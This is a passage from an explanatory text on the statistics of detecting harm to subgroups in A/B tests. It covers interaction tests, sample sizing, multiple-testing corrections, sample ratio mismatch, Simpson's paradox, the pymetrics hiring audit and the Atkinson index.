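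Medical researchers have treated a significant result in one subgroup but not another as evidence of a difference often enough that their reporting guidelines warn against it. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* says trial reports should assess whether the subgroup effects differ, and give the estimated difference with its confidence interval as well as a p-value. It cites a survey in which 35 of 50 trial reports included subgroup analyses, but only 42% of those used an interaction test, which tests for such a difference. In *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis*, Godolphin, Tweed and Fisher (2026) construct a trial of a blood pressure drug that cuts deaths by 27% among older patients and 29% among younger ones. Only the result for older patients is significant, but the interaction test gives p = 0.89, so the trial provides little evidence that the effects differ.

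With a yes-or-no outcome, the result of the interaction test can also depend on whether the analyst measures effects in percentage points or as lift. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* therefore recommends choosing the measure before looking at the data, and preferring the one investigators expect to vary least across subgroups. That preference is more useful to doctors who want to apply one figure to new patients than to a team counting how many applicants a group gains or loses.

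The interaction test doesn't replace the subgroup effect, which is still what shows whether the new ranking harms women.

### How many users an interaction takes

Suppose N users enter a test, half in each version, and the outcome has the same variance σ² throughout. Each version's mean rests on N/2 users, so the overall effect has variance

σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N.

A group that makes up a share p of users has only pN/2 members in each version, which gives its subgroup effect a variance of 4σ²/(pN). For everyone else the variance is 4σ²/((1 − p)N). The variance of the interaction is the sum:

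4σ²/(pN) + 4σ²/((1 − p)N) = 4σ²/(N·p(1 − p)).

For two equal groups, p(1 − p) is 1/4, so the variance of the estimated interaction is four times that of the overall effect. The team therefore needs four times as many users to detect an interaction as large as the overall effect, and 16 times as many to detect one half as large. Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018) takes its title from this reasoning.

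Smaller groups cost more. Reichmann, LaValley and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor on power*, derive the same variance for clinical trials. They also calculate how many patients a trial needs for 80% power to detect an interaction half as large as the outcome's standard deviation. The last column gives their results:

| Share of the smaller group | Sample needed, relative to the overall effect: interaction equally large | Interaction half as large | Patients needed in Reichmann and colleagues' example |
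|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times | 16 times | 512 |
| 40% | 4.2 times | 17 times | 532 |
| 30% | 4.8 times | 19 times | 608 |
| 20% | 6.3 times | 25 times | 798 |
| 10% | 11 times | 44 times | 1,418 |

The required sample size hardly changes as the group's share falls from half to about 30%, but it climbs quickly below that. Overestimating the group's share also reduces the trial's power. By the same formula, a trial with 1,418 patients has only about a 53% chance of detecting the interaction if the group turns out to be 5% of patients instead of 10%.

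Most platforms size a test for the overall effect and look at subgroups afterwards. Gelman considers a test with 80% power to detect the overall effect, which means the effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero. An interaction half that size, with twice the standard error, is only 0.7 standard errors from zero, and the test will detect it about 10% of the time. The estimates that reach significance also exaggerate the interaction, because they have to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. They average 2.4, more than three times the true value.

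The factor of 16 applies when the interaction is half the overall effect, for example when one group gains 25 and the other gains 15. In Gelman's 2023 follow-up under the same title, the factor falls to 4 with gains of 30 and 10, and to 1 with gains of 40 and 0.

On the job site the effects have opposite signs, so they partly cancel in the average. The interaction is five times the overall effect, and the team could detect it with about a sixth of the users that the overall effect requires. A test can therefore detect that a change helps one group and harms another before it detects any overall effect. When both groups benefit but one benefits more, the difference is much harder to detect. If a ranking raised men's applications by 0.5 points and women's by 0.3, a test with just enough users to detect the average gain would almost certainly miss the difference.

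### Microsoft's Windows setup screens

In 2018 Microsoft was considering a new design for the screens that guide people through setting up a Windows 10 computer. The existing screens were blue. The new design, called Light, had paler colours and more graphics, and the team hoped it would lead more people to sign up for Microsoft's services. *Towards Inclusive Software Engineering Through A/B Testing* (Niculescu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes the test that followed.

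The team built web mock-ups of both designs and paid people who had recently bought a Windows PC to click through one of them. Each version had about 150 participants, enough to detect a change of roughly 15% in sign-up rates. Afterwards the participants answered demographic questions, which the real setup process does not ask.

Overall, the team found no statistically significant difference between the designs. When it split the results by gender, two screens stood out. One offered OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage, and the other offered its Office 365 subscription.

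| Change in sign-ups with the Light design | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| OneDrive | +18% | −21% |
| Office 365 | +39% | −39% |

Niculescu and colleagues call these results borderline significant. They withhold the underlying sign-up rates and give no p-values. The percentages are probably relative lifts, because with about 75 people of each gender per version, a difference of 39 percentage points would be almost five standard errors from zero, well beyond borderline significance.

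The team saw this pattern partly by luck, because it happened to recruit equal numbers of men and women without planning to. Suppose both genders sign up for OneDrive at the same rate under the blue design. In a balanced sample, the overall change is 0.5 × 18 − 0.5 × 21 = −1.5%. If only 20% of the participants had been women, the overall change would have been 0.2 × 18 − 0.8 × 21 = −13.2%, and the blue design would have looked clearly better. Niculescu and colleagues make this point about testing in general, since women are under-represented in many computing datasets. A team that knows each participant's gender can correct the average by weighting the subgroup effects by each group's share of the intended users, but the estimate for a small group will still be imprecise.

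### How far to trust a pattern noticed afterwards

The evidence for the setup-screen pattern is stronger than the word "borderline" suggests. Niculescu and colleagues do not report an interaction test, but a rough one is possible. If the effects on women and men are each about 1.9 standard errors from zero in opposite directions, the interaction is (1.9 + 1.9)/√2 ≈ 2.7 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.007. The results for the two screens also agree, but they aren't independent tests because the same 300 or so people saw both.

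Still, nobody had predicted the pattern. The team could examine several screens and several demographic characteristics, and the published figures are the two largest gender differences it found. A search like that will produce some striking results by chance, and the largest estimates are usually too high. The participants were also paid to click through a mock-up, so those who accepted cloud storage didn't hand over any files.

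*Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) repeats a 1991 warning that medical trials sized to detect an overall effect tend to yield effects that reverse direction between groups and then fail to replicate. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* (Bath, Howard and Hacke, 2025) examines five treatments that had no significant effect overall but seemed to help one kind of patient. Researchers then tested each treatment in a second trial on patients of that kind. Four of these trials found no significant benefit, and the fifth was stopped early for futility and remains unpublished.

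Clomethiazole, a drug meant to protect brain cells, is a good example because its first trial looked convincing. Among its 1,360 patients, those with severe strokes seemed to do much better on the drug. The researchers had chosen stroke severity as a subgroup in advance, and the interaction test gave p = 0.03. The second trial enrolled 1,198 patients with severe strokes, though it defined severity differently, and the drug's estimated effect was slightly harmful.

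Bath and colleagues would pursue such a pattern only if the researchers had defined the subgroup beforehand, tested few others, and found both a significant interaction and a significant effect in the group of interest. They also want a plausible explanation for why one group responds and the other doesn't. The Windows result does not meet most of these conditions, and Niculescu and colleagues don't explain why paler screens would put men off.

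Bath and colleagues require strong evidence partly because a second stroke trial takes years and exposes patients to risk. Repeating a test of mock-ups takes little time and poses little risk, so the gender pattern was worth testing again, even though it was too weak to justify choosing a design. If the true interaction were half as large as the estimate, a new test would need about 1,300 participants for 80% power. Gender would then be a group chosen in advance, so the team could accept the result as it stands.

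### Microsoft's three adjustments

Microsoft responded by changing its dashboards for Windows experiments generally, so that they now label users by group and flag a metric when a group's result stands out. Niculescu and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up test on the number of distinct searches. The change has a significant effect on women, but the overall p-value is 0.70 because unaffected men outnumber them. An engineer can click on the flag to see each group's estimate and size. Another view shows every metric for one group, so the engineer can check whether sign-ups moved on one screen or on all of them. A significant effect on women but not on men is not evidence of an interaction, so an engineer who wants to claim a difference has to test for it.

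Microsoft also wrote material to train engineers to think about affected groups before testing a change and again before releasing it. The material applies to changes that users never see as well. A new networking protocol, for example, may work badly in countries with less advanced infrastructure.

The remaining adjustment concerns sample size. Windows teams usually test on the smallest sample that will do, because this limits both the harm from a bad change and the cost of collecting data. But a sample that is just large enough for the whole population is too small for any group within it. Engineers now calculate the number of users each group k needs in each version:

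nₖ = [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] × ((1.96 + 0.84)/(p_A − p_B))².

Here p_A and p_B are the group's expected rates in the control and the treatment. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance threshold and 80% power. The engineers divide nₖ by the group's share of users, since a random sample has to be that much larger to include enough members of the group. They do this for every group and metric and use the largest resulting sample size.

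Take a sign-up rate that rises from 10% to 11%:

n = (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.11 × 0.89) × (2.8/0.01)² ≈ 15,000 users per version.

If a group makes up 5% of users, detecting the same rise within it takes about 295,000 users per version, because the test needs just under 15,000 group members in each. Groups may also start from different rates, which changes the number needed. Detecting a rise from 50% to 51% takes about 39,000 group members per version, because a yes-or-no outcome varies most when the rate is near one half.

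This formula gives the sample needed to measure each group's own effect. To detect an interaction of the same size (a difference between the group's effect and everyone else's), the team also has to divide by 1 − p. That doubles the sample for a group that makes up half of users, but only raises it from 295,000 to about 310,000 for the 5% group, because the test already measures the effect on the other 95% very precisely. An interaction smaller than the group's own effect requires a much larger sample. If the group gains 1 point and everyone else gains 0.5, detecting the half-point difference takes about 1.2 million users per version.

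### Stratified and targeted sampling

A platform that cannot add more users to a test might use stratified sampling to make the test more sensitive. It divides users into groups (strata) beforehand and randomizes within each, so that, for example, exactly half of the women get each version. *Subset Selection for Stratified Sampling in Online Controlled Experiments* (2025) attributes the gain in sensitivity to lower variance in each version's mean. Stratifying removes the part of that variance that comes from an uneven mix of groups. It therefore works best when outcomes differ a lot between strata, which is also when Kohavi and Longbotham recommend blocking, a closely related technique.

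Stratifying changes little for a large subgroup. The job site's test included 80,000 women, and a random hash would put between 39,700 and 40,300 of them in each version 95% of the time. Men and women also already had the same application rate, so an uneven mix would not have affected the overall comparison. Stratifying is more useful for a group of 40 people, which chance could easily split 26 to 14. But it doesn't add members of the group to the test, and having too few is usually the main problem.

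Targeted sampling brings more members of a small group into the test. The platform admits a larger share of that group than of everyone else, then randomizes as usual. In the sign-up example, it could put 15,000 members of the 5% group and 15,000 other users in each version, so each version would need 30,000 users instead of 295,000. Reichmann and colleagues simulated a form of this called quota sampling, in which a trial recruits a fixed number of patients of each kind. Power stayed at 80% or slightly above in every scenario. They warn that such a trial may have to turn people away, take longer, and end up with patients who are less typical of the population.

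Niculescu and colleagues found targeted sampling impractical at Windows because user characteristics are correlated. Laptops are more common in the United States, so a sample with extra laptops also has extra Americans, which distorts the results for other groups. Targeting is also difficult because Windows often has no data about a person setting up a new computer. It may collect the relevant data later, but by then the person has already seen one of the designs.

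That second obstacle rules out both targeting and stratifying on a setup screen. It matters much less on a site where members log in and the company already has the characteristic on record. Overlap between characteristics is also manageable if the platform chooses users at random within the targeted group, because the estimate for that group then remains valid and the analyst can reweight to correct the overall average. On the job site, a test with equal numbers of men and women would give a raw average effect of 0.2 points, and weighting by the true shares of 60% and 40% would correct it to 0.4. Niculescu and colleagues concede that relying on large random samples is inefficient.

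### Using data from before the test

The other way to gain precision is to reduce σ², much of which comes from differences between users that existed before the test began. Some members of the job site apply for jobs every week, while others almost never do. If the women who got the new ranking happened to have applied more often in the previous month than the women who didn't, part of any later difference between the two groups comes from that earlier gap, and the analyst can subtract it.

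Deng, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data*, introduced the standard method, known as CUPED. For each version it replaces the mean outcome Ȳ with

adjusted mean = Ȳ − θ(X̄ − X̄_all), with θ = cov(Y, X)/var(X),

where X is a measurement from before the test, such as the previous month's applications, X̄ is its mean in that version and X̄_all its mean across both. The adjustment leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of the variance, where ρ is the correlation between X and Y. At Bing it cut the variance by about half, which is worth as much as doubling the number of users and implies a correlation of about 0.7. Microsoft's *Deep Dive Into Variance Reduction* describes how the company's experimentation platform applies the method.

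An equally good result would cut the sample for the 5% group from 295,000 to about 148,000 per version. But CUPED improves the overall estimate just as much if the correlation is the same, so detecting an interaction as large as the overall effect for a 10% group still takes 11 times the sample needed to detect the overall effect.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) report in *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* that several companies estimate a single θ from all users in both versions. When effects differ between users, which is what a subgroup analysis is meant to detect, this common shortcut can increase the variance instead of reducing it. At ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, it more than tripled the standard error in about one experiment in a thousand. Estimating θ separately for each version avoids the problem. In a subgroup analysis, it makes sense to estimate θ separately within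 each group too, since past behaviour may predict men's applications better than women's, or the reverse.

CUPED also needs relevant data from before the test. *Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests* (2025) notes that many experiments have no such data, or only data unrelated to the metric. A test of a setup screen often has none, because setup is often the first thing a user does on the machine. The job site has the same problem with anyone who joined last week. If immigrants or recent graduates make up an unusually large share of its new members, the adjustment will help least in estimating how the ranking affects them.

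## False alarms and hidden harms in subgroup results

A team that names one group in advance has a single result to interpret. But most platforms record dozens of characteristics for each user, and an analyst who splits a test by all of them can report harm to a group that the change didn't affect, or overlook a group that it harmed. Several standard protections against false alarms also make harm easier to miss.

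### Testing many groups at once

Suppose the job site's new ranking affects nobody, and an analyst tests its effect in 20 groups at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Xie, Chen and Shi (2018), in *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments*, simulated 30 subgroups with no true effects, and the usual test wrongly flagged three of them. They worked at Snap, where the testing platform reported hundreds to thousands of metrics for each experiment. Even 100 metrics for 20 groups require 2,000 tests, which at a 5% significance level would produce about 100 false alarms if the change had no effect.

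The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 tests the analyst flags a group only if its p-value is below 0.0025. This brings the chance of any false alarm back down to about 5%. But if one group really is worse off, and the test had an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% threshold, the correction lowers that chance to 41%. Getting back to 80% takes about 90% more users.

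A less severe option is to control the false discovery rate, the average share of flagged groups that are false alarms. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, works like this for m groups and a target rate q:

1. Rank the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with q/m, the next with 2q/m, and so on up to q.
3. Find the last p-value in the ranking that is within its limit, and flag that group and every group ranked before it.

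An analyst tests 20 groups, for example, and the six smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.009, 0.03 and 0.045, with the rest above 0.2. Without correction, the analyst flags six groups. A Bonferroni correction leaves one. Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% leaves four, because 0.009 is the largest p-value within its limit, which is 0.010 for the fourth smallest. At 20%, the rate Xie and colleagues chose for a real Snap experiment, all six remain.

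In that experiment the procedure picked out English-speaking countries, where the effect was below average, and non-English-speaking countries, where it was above average. The team then realized that the new layout favoured non-English content and suppressed good content in English. Uncorrected tests would have flagged many more countries. The procedure's guarantee requires tests that are independent or positively related in a particular way. It helps that countries don't overlap, as groups such as women, under-25s and Android users do. In Xie and colleagues' simulations, the procedure exceeded its target rate when the characteristics were correlated and the effects were small.

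A team can also limit the number of tests by pre-registration, which means writing down the groups and metrics before the experiment starts. However, these tests miss any harm nobody predicted. Snap's team, for example, understood the language pattern only after seeing the list of countries. With replication, a team still searches widely but tests the flagged groups again on new users. The table compares these options for 20 groups, assuming independent tests that each have 80% power at the 5% level.

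| Approach | Chance of any false alarm if the change affects nobody | Chance of detecting one harmed group |
|---|---|---|
| Test all 20 groups at 5% | 64% | 80% |
| Bonferroni | 5% | 41% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% | 5% | Slightly over 41%, more if other groups are harmed too |
| Pre-register three groups, no correction | 14% | 80% if the harmed group is one of the three, otherwise 0% |
| Test all 20, then retest flagged groups on as many new users | 2.5% | 64% |

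A false alarm in a fairness check takes up some of an analyst's time, but a missed harm continues for as long as the product does. This favours a first screen that flags possible harms even on weak evidence, followed by a retest of whatever it flags. The retest exposes more people to a version that may be harming them, so it should be no larger than necessary.

### Why the worst result looks worse than it is

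An analyst with 20 estimates will usually look first at the worst one. That group may really have done badly, but its estimate is probably also too low by chance, since both make an estimate more likely to be the lowest. Suppose the new ranking lowers the application rate by 0.2 percentage points in every group, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.5 points. The lowest of 20 such estimates averages 1.87 standard errors below the true effect, so the group with that estimate appears to lose about 1.1 points, more than five times its real loss.

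This exaggeration is called the winner's curse, a term experimenters usually apply to the changes with the best results. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates choosing a version from estimating its effect, and notes that the loss from a wrong choice depends only on which version the team picks. Similarly, an analyst can use the raw estimates to decide which of several similar-sized groups to retest, but the exaggeration matters when someone reports how much harm the change did.

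New data from a retest give an estimate free of this bias. Without a retest, the analyst can shrink each estimate towards zero:

shrunken estimate = estimate × τ²/(τ² + SE²),

where τ is the typical size of true effects, learned from past experiments. If τ is 0.25 points, the multiplier is 0.2, and the apparent loss of 1.1 points becomes 0.2. Unfortunately, the formula treats real disasters the same way. A group that truly lost 2 points, and whose estimate is accurate, would appear to have lost 0.4. Small groups have the largest standard errors, so their estimates shrink the most.

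Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, propose a version of shrinkage that reduces large estimates less. By their formula, the loss of 2 points would become 1.6, and the loss of 1.1 would become 0.6. They tested it on 167 experiments that Meta had run twice. Using the hybrid method instead of the raw estimates to predict the second result reduced the average error by 21%, compared with 12% for ordinary shrinkage. These estimates were for whole experiments, and subgroup estimates are noisier. Mudd and colleagues consider large-scale replication prohibitively expensive. That is a fair objection to repeating every test, but it is weaker when only a few groups would be retested.

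### Checking the results every day

The job site fixed its end date in advance so that it would not stop the test just when chance made the result look significant. Without a fixed end date, repeated checks quickly raise the rate of false alarms. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, simulates a school trial with no true effect, in which an analyst checks the results 100 times as enrolment grows from 10 to 1,000 pupils per group. The analyst finds a "significant" effect at some point in 37.6% of trials. The figure would be over 99% if the checks were independent, but each check reuses most of the data from the one before. In *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026), a simulated analyst looks at an ordinary 95% interval after each batch of data and stops once it lies entirely above zero. The false positive rate is 16.38%, compared with 2.5% for a single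 planned look.

Teams that cannot wait for a fixed end date can use the p-values defined in *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015), which remain valid however often someone checks them. In the school simulation, methods of this kind had false-positive rates of about 2% when 5% was allowed, so they were stricter than necessary and had less power to detect real differences.

In a group sequential design, experimenters check the results on a fixed schedule, with a threshold for each check. *Let Them Peek* (Perini, Garrard and colleagues, 2026) describes one such design for Meta. From the fifth day, the design calculates the probability that the final result will pass the launch threshold, and stops the test if that probability is high or low enough. On about 2,000 experiments, the average length fell from 14 days to about 8, while the false positive rate and power stayed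 consistent with their targets of 10% and 80%.

Those targets apply to one overall metric. If users arrive at a steady rate, stopping after 8 days instead of 14 makes every group's standard error about a third larger, so the test may miss a harm that two weeks of data would have revealed. Stopping early also exaggerates the estimated effect, because the test tends to stop when chance has moved the result towards a threshold. A platform that wants to check subgroups therefore needs a minimum sample from each group before it stops a test early.

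### Missing users and sample ratio mismatch

Even a perfectly planned analysis fails if some users disappear from the data in one version more often than in the other. A sample ratio mismatch is the usual sign of this. The standard check is a chi-squared test on the number of users in each version:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)²/expected,

where the expected count is the total number of users times the planned share. SRM Checker's *Frequently Asked Questions*, published alongside a now-retired browser tool, works through a planned even split of 1,000 visitors. With 502 and 498, χ² is 0.016 and the p-value is 0.90. With 600 and 400, χ² is 40 and the p-value is below one in a billion. The percentages alone aren't enough, because the same 50.2% in a test with a million visitors gives χ² = 16 and a p-value of about 0.00006.

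Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* reports that about 6% of the company's A/B tests have a sample ratio mismatch. Microsoft withholds an A/B test's results if the chi-squared test for a mismatch gives a p-value below 0.0005, a low threshold that keeps false alarms rare. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) points out that the chi-squared test is valid only if the team runs it once, and develops a version for continuous checking.

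Users missing from the data are rarely typical. When Microsoft's MSN site increased the number of cards in an image carousel from 12 to 16, some people used the longer carousel so much that a filter misclassified them as bots and removed them. Engagement seemed to fall, but restoring these users to the data showed that it had risen.

SRM Checker describes a real test that recorded 9,463 visitors in the control group and 7,681 in the treatment group. The conversion rate, meaning the share who signed up or bought something, looked slightly better in the treatment group, at 2.51% against 2.48%. But the new page took about five seconds longer to load, which interfered with tracking, and the missing visitors were disproportionately users of mobile devices and Internet Explorer. If none of them converted, the treatment rate was 2.04%, which is 18% below the control rate. If all of them did, it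 was about 21%. This range is too wide to show whether the new page helped, which is why the usual advice is to find the fault and run the test again.

A fault can also affect too few people to show up in the total. In 2015, Twitter described an experiment whose treatment loaded extra files. Each user's browser sent a message to record the user as a participant, and the extra loading made this message slightly more likely to fail on slow connections. People with slow connections were therefore more likely to be recorded in the control group than in the treatment group.

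Twitter gave no figures, but suppose the same happened on the job site, where 10% of members have slow connections and the treatment group loses 6% of them:

| | Control | Treatment | χ² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All members | 100,000 | 99,400 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| Members with slow connections | 10,000 | 9,400 | 18.6 | 0.00002 |

The test passes the check overall but fails it badly in the affected group. Suppose the slower page also cut applications from these members from 800 to 750, and that none of the 600 missing members applied. The true rate fell from 8.0% to 7.5%, but the analyst divides 750 by the 9,400 members in the data and gets 8.0%. The harm doesn't show up because the data exclude the people with the slowest connections. Connection speed can differ by country and income, so the same fault could distort a comparison of those groups.

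Microsoft's diagnostic tool shows the mismatch test for every segment of users. The testing-software company Optimizely does not check within segments, and tells customers to use segments only for exploration. It argues that anything that raises the chance of a bad outcome in every segment also raises it overall. That is true, but a fault confined to a tenth of users can be too small to detect in the total, and opposite mismatches in two groups can cancel out. Checking 20 groups at Microsoft's threshold adds only about a 1% chance of a false alarm. These checks still won't detect problems in very small groups. With 1,000 members in one version and 940 in the other, the same 6% loss gives a p-value of 0.17.

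### Sorting users by what they did during the test

Sorting members by their activity during the test can produce a false effect in every group. Suppose the job site's new ranking does not affect anyone's applications but makes some casual members browse more. Each version has 10,000 members, of whom 1,000 apply. The analyst calls members "active" if they visited at least three times during the test.

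| | Applied, old ranking | Applied, new ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Active members | 600 of 2,000 (30%) | 800 of 4,000 (20%) |
| Other members | 400 of 8,000 (5%) | 200 of 6,000 (3.3%) |
| All members | 1,000 of 10,000 (10%) | 1,000 of 10,000 (10%) |

The ranking changed nobody's decision to apply, but it appears to harm both groups, and active members far more, because it moved 2,000 people into the active group. These people apply less often than the members who were already active and more often than those who stayed in the other group, so the average fell in both groups.

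To avoid this, the analyst sorts members by their visits in the month before the test. Members who have just joined have no such history and need their own category, or the analysis will miss harm to newcomers. Demographic data should also come from before the test. If a new design prompts women more successfully than men to fill in their gender, the members with a recorded gender will differ between the two versions, so the analyst should use what the profile contained on the day before the test. Kohavi and Longbotham warn against the related mistake of analysing only users who have stayed active for a long time, such as two months. If a change drives people away, that analysis leaves out the people it harmed most.

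A mismatch test within each group would catch the error in the table, where one arm has 2,000 active members and the other has 4,000. It would miss a change that moved equal numbers of people into and out of the active group.

### When the treated share changes during a rollout

The job site split users evenly between its rankings throughout the rollout. Changing the split partway can reverse the sign of the measured effect. Suppose the site instead gives the new ranking to 10% of women who arrive in the last week of December and 50% of those who arrive in the first week of January, when more people are looking for work. Each woman counts once, in the week she arrives.

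| Women who applied | Old ranking | New ranking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| December | 9,000 of 90,000 (10%) | 900 of 10,000 (9%) | −1 point |
| January | 8,000 of 50,000 (16%) | 7,500 of 50,000 (15%) | −1 point |
| Both weeks | 17,000 of 140,000 (12.1%) | 8,400 of 60,000 (14.0%) | +1.9 points |

The new ranking harms women in both weeks but appears to help them overall. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox. Five-sixths of the women with the new ranking arrived in January, compared with just over a third of the women with the old one, so the pooled comparison mostly measures the difference between December and January. If men applied at the same rate in both weeks, their pooled result would be correct, and the analyst would see an interaction between ranking and gender caused by the difference between the weeks.

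A mismatch test that allows for the planned change in shares would not detect this problem. The analyst can instead calculate the effect separately for each week and average the two results, which gives −1 point. Discarding the early weeks also removes the problem, but it leaves less data, which matters most for small groups.

### The pymetrics hiring assessments

Pooling can also hide a disparity when nothing has changed over time. The clearest published case is in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study of the hiring-software company pymetrics. It is an observational audit that measures baseline gaps between groups. Unlike in an A/B test, applicants were not randomly assigned to algorithms, and the study does not measure the effects of a change.

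Applicants to pymetrics's clients played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, the company trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model then scored the applicants and recommended some of them. Employers typically rejected the rest. The researchers obtained 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, covering December 2018 to December 2022.

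They applied the four-fifths rule, which US regulators use as a reason to look more closely at an employer. A position shows adverse impact if the algorithm recommends a group at less than 80% of the rate for the most-recommended group and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, the algorithms recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. An earlier analysis by pymetrics's own researchers, which reported only aggregate results, had also found nothing that would prompt scrutiny.

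Position by position, the picture is different:

| Group | Positions analysed | Share with adverse impact, uncorrected | After Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

About 26% of applications from Black applicants went to positions that still showed adverse impact against them after correction. If Black applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most-recommended group, another 11,513 of their applications would have received a recommendation. Bommasani and colleagues give an extreme example of how overall rates can mask such disparities. If an algorithm recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, the overall rates for men and women could still be equal.

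The correction removes about 54 positions from the count for Black applicants. Some were probably false alarms and others probably real disparities, but the data are not enough to tell which are which. Bommasani and colleagues note that regulators may investigate individual employers, for whom the uncorrected result may be just as relevant. However, the rule compares each group with the group that had the best rate at that position, and that rate is partly due to luck. Some ratios therefore look worse than they are, especially for positions with few applicants.

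The researchers expect they underestimated the total. About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four groups, and the analysis excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants reported their race. The researchers also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, and could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served employers equally well. The results therefore show unequal recommendation rates, which can justify an investigation, but they do not show that any employer broke the law.

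A subgroup result can hide harm when opposite effects within the group cancel out. If a new ranking helps women looking for nursing jobs and harms women looking for engineering jobs, the average effect for women may be close to zero. To detect the harm, the team needs to split the results by job type as well as gender, which multiplies the number of tests and shrinks each sample.

### "No significant difference" in a small group

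When samples are small, the significance requirement in the four-fifths rule can keep a large disparity from counting as adverse impact. Suppose 40 white and 15 Black applicants for one position report their race, and the algorithm recommends 24 of the white applicants (60%) and 6 of the Black applicants (40%). The ratio is 0.67, far below four-fifths, but the difference is only 1.3 standard errors from zero, so the position counts as having no adverse impact.

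A significance test assumes there is no difference unless the data provide strong evidence of one. Small samples almost never do, so a non-significant result is a poor basis for declaring a change fair. A team can do better by stating in advance the largest loss it would tolerate, then comparing that limit with the confidence interval.

Suppose the job site will accept a loss of less than 1 percentage point in any group's application rate, starting from 12%:

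| Members of the group in each version | Estimated effect (points) | 95% interval | Usual test | Against the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | −0.5 | −2.5 to 1.5 | Not significant | Undecided |
| 40,000 | −0.2 | −0.7 to 0.3 | Not significant | Within tolerance |
| 400,000 | −0.3 | −0.4 to −0.2 | Significant | Within tolerance |
| 40,000 (the site's women) | −0.8 | −1.2 to −0.4 | Significant | Undecided |

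The usual test gives the same result for the groups in the top two rows, but the smaller group could have lost a fifth of its applicants. The loss for the 400,000 members in the third row is real but smaller than the site said it would accept. The site knows that the new ranking harms women, but not whether the harm exceeds one point.

An equivalence test formalizes this comparison. It assumes the effect is outside the tolerance unless the data rule that out. It usually consists of two one-sided tests, here one against a loss of a point or more and one against a gain of a point or more. At the 5% level, a group passes if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −1 and 1. A team that worries only about harm can drop the test against gains, leaving what medical researchers call a non-inferiority test. A team concerned with unequal effects rather than losses can set the tolerance on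 the interaction instead, though this requires a larger sample.

If the change truly has no effect on a group, the site needs about 16,600 members of that group in each version for an 80% chance that the 95% interval stays above −1. Halving the tolerance quadruples that number. The team has to choose the tolerance before it sees the data. Otherwise, it could choose one just wide enough for every group to pass.

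With this approach, declaring all 20 groups within tolerance requires no Bonferroni correction. If one of them does lose a point or more, the team will wrongly make this declaration only if that group passes by luck, and with 95% intervals the chance of that is at most 2.5%. However, getting every group to pass is difficult. Even if the change affects nobody and each group has an 80% chance of passing, the chance that all 20 pass is about 1% if the tests are independent. The team should report any groups that don't pass as undecided, and it can extend the test for them or include more of their members.

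## Measuring inequality across all users at once

Splitting a test by gender or country finds harm only to the groups someone thought to check. It can also produce more results than anyone can read. LinkedIn typically had 500 to 600 experiments running at once, according to WiDS Worldwide's *Using Data To Create Economic Opportunities For All Members Of Global Workforce* (2020). LinkedIn's researchers therefore built two measures that summarize an experiment's effect on inequality as one number per metric, so a computer can scan every test and flag the extreme ones. The Atkinson index measures how unequally a metric is distributed across all users, without sorting them into groups. The deviation-from-equal-representation statistic, or DER, measures how far apart the averages of chosen groups are.

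### The Atkinson index

Suppose ten people each visit a site once a day. One change doubles everyone's visits, while another gives four people five visits each and drives the other six away. Both raise the average from 1 to 2, so an ordinary A/B test reports the same lift of 100%. *Fairness through Experimentation* uses a similar example to explain why LinkedIn adopted an index that the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed in 1970 and that economists use to compare income inequality between countries. For n users with values x₁ to xₙ and average x̄, it is

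A = 1 − [(1/n) × Σ xᵢ^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)) / x̄,

where ε is the inequality-aversion parameter. For two users with 1 and 9 sessions and ε = 0.5, the calculation goes like this:

1. Raise each value to the power 1 − ε, which here means taking square roots: 1 and 3.
2. Average the results: 2.
3. Undo the power by squaring: 4.
4. Divide by the ordinary average, 5, and subtract from 1: 1 − 4/5 = 0.2.

The 4 from the third step is called the equally distributed equivalent. Someone with this ε would be just as satisfied if both users had 4 sessions, for a total of 8 instead of 10. The index is the share of sessions this person would give up for perfect equality. It is 0 when everyone has the same value, as after the change that doubled all ten people's visits. It is 0.6 after the change that drove six of them away.

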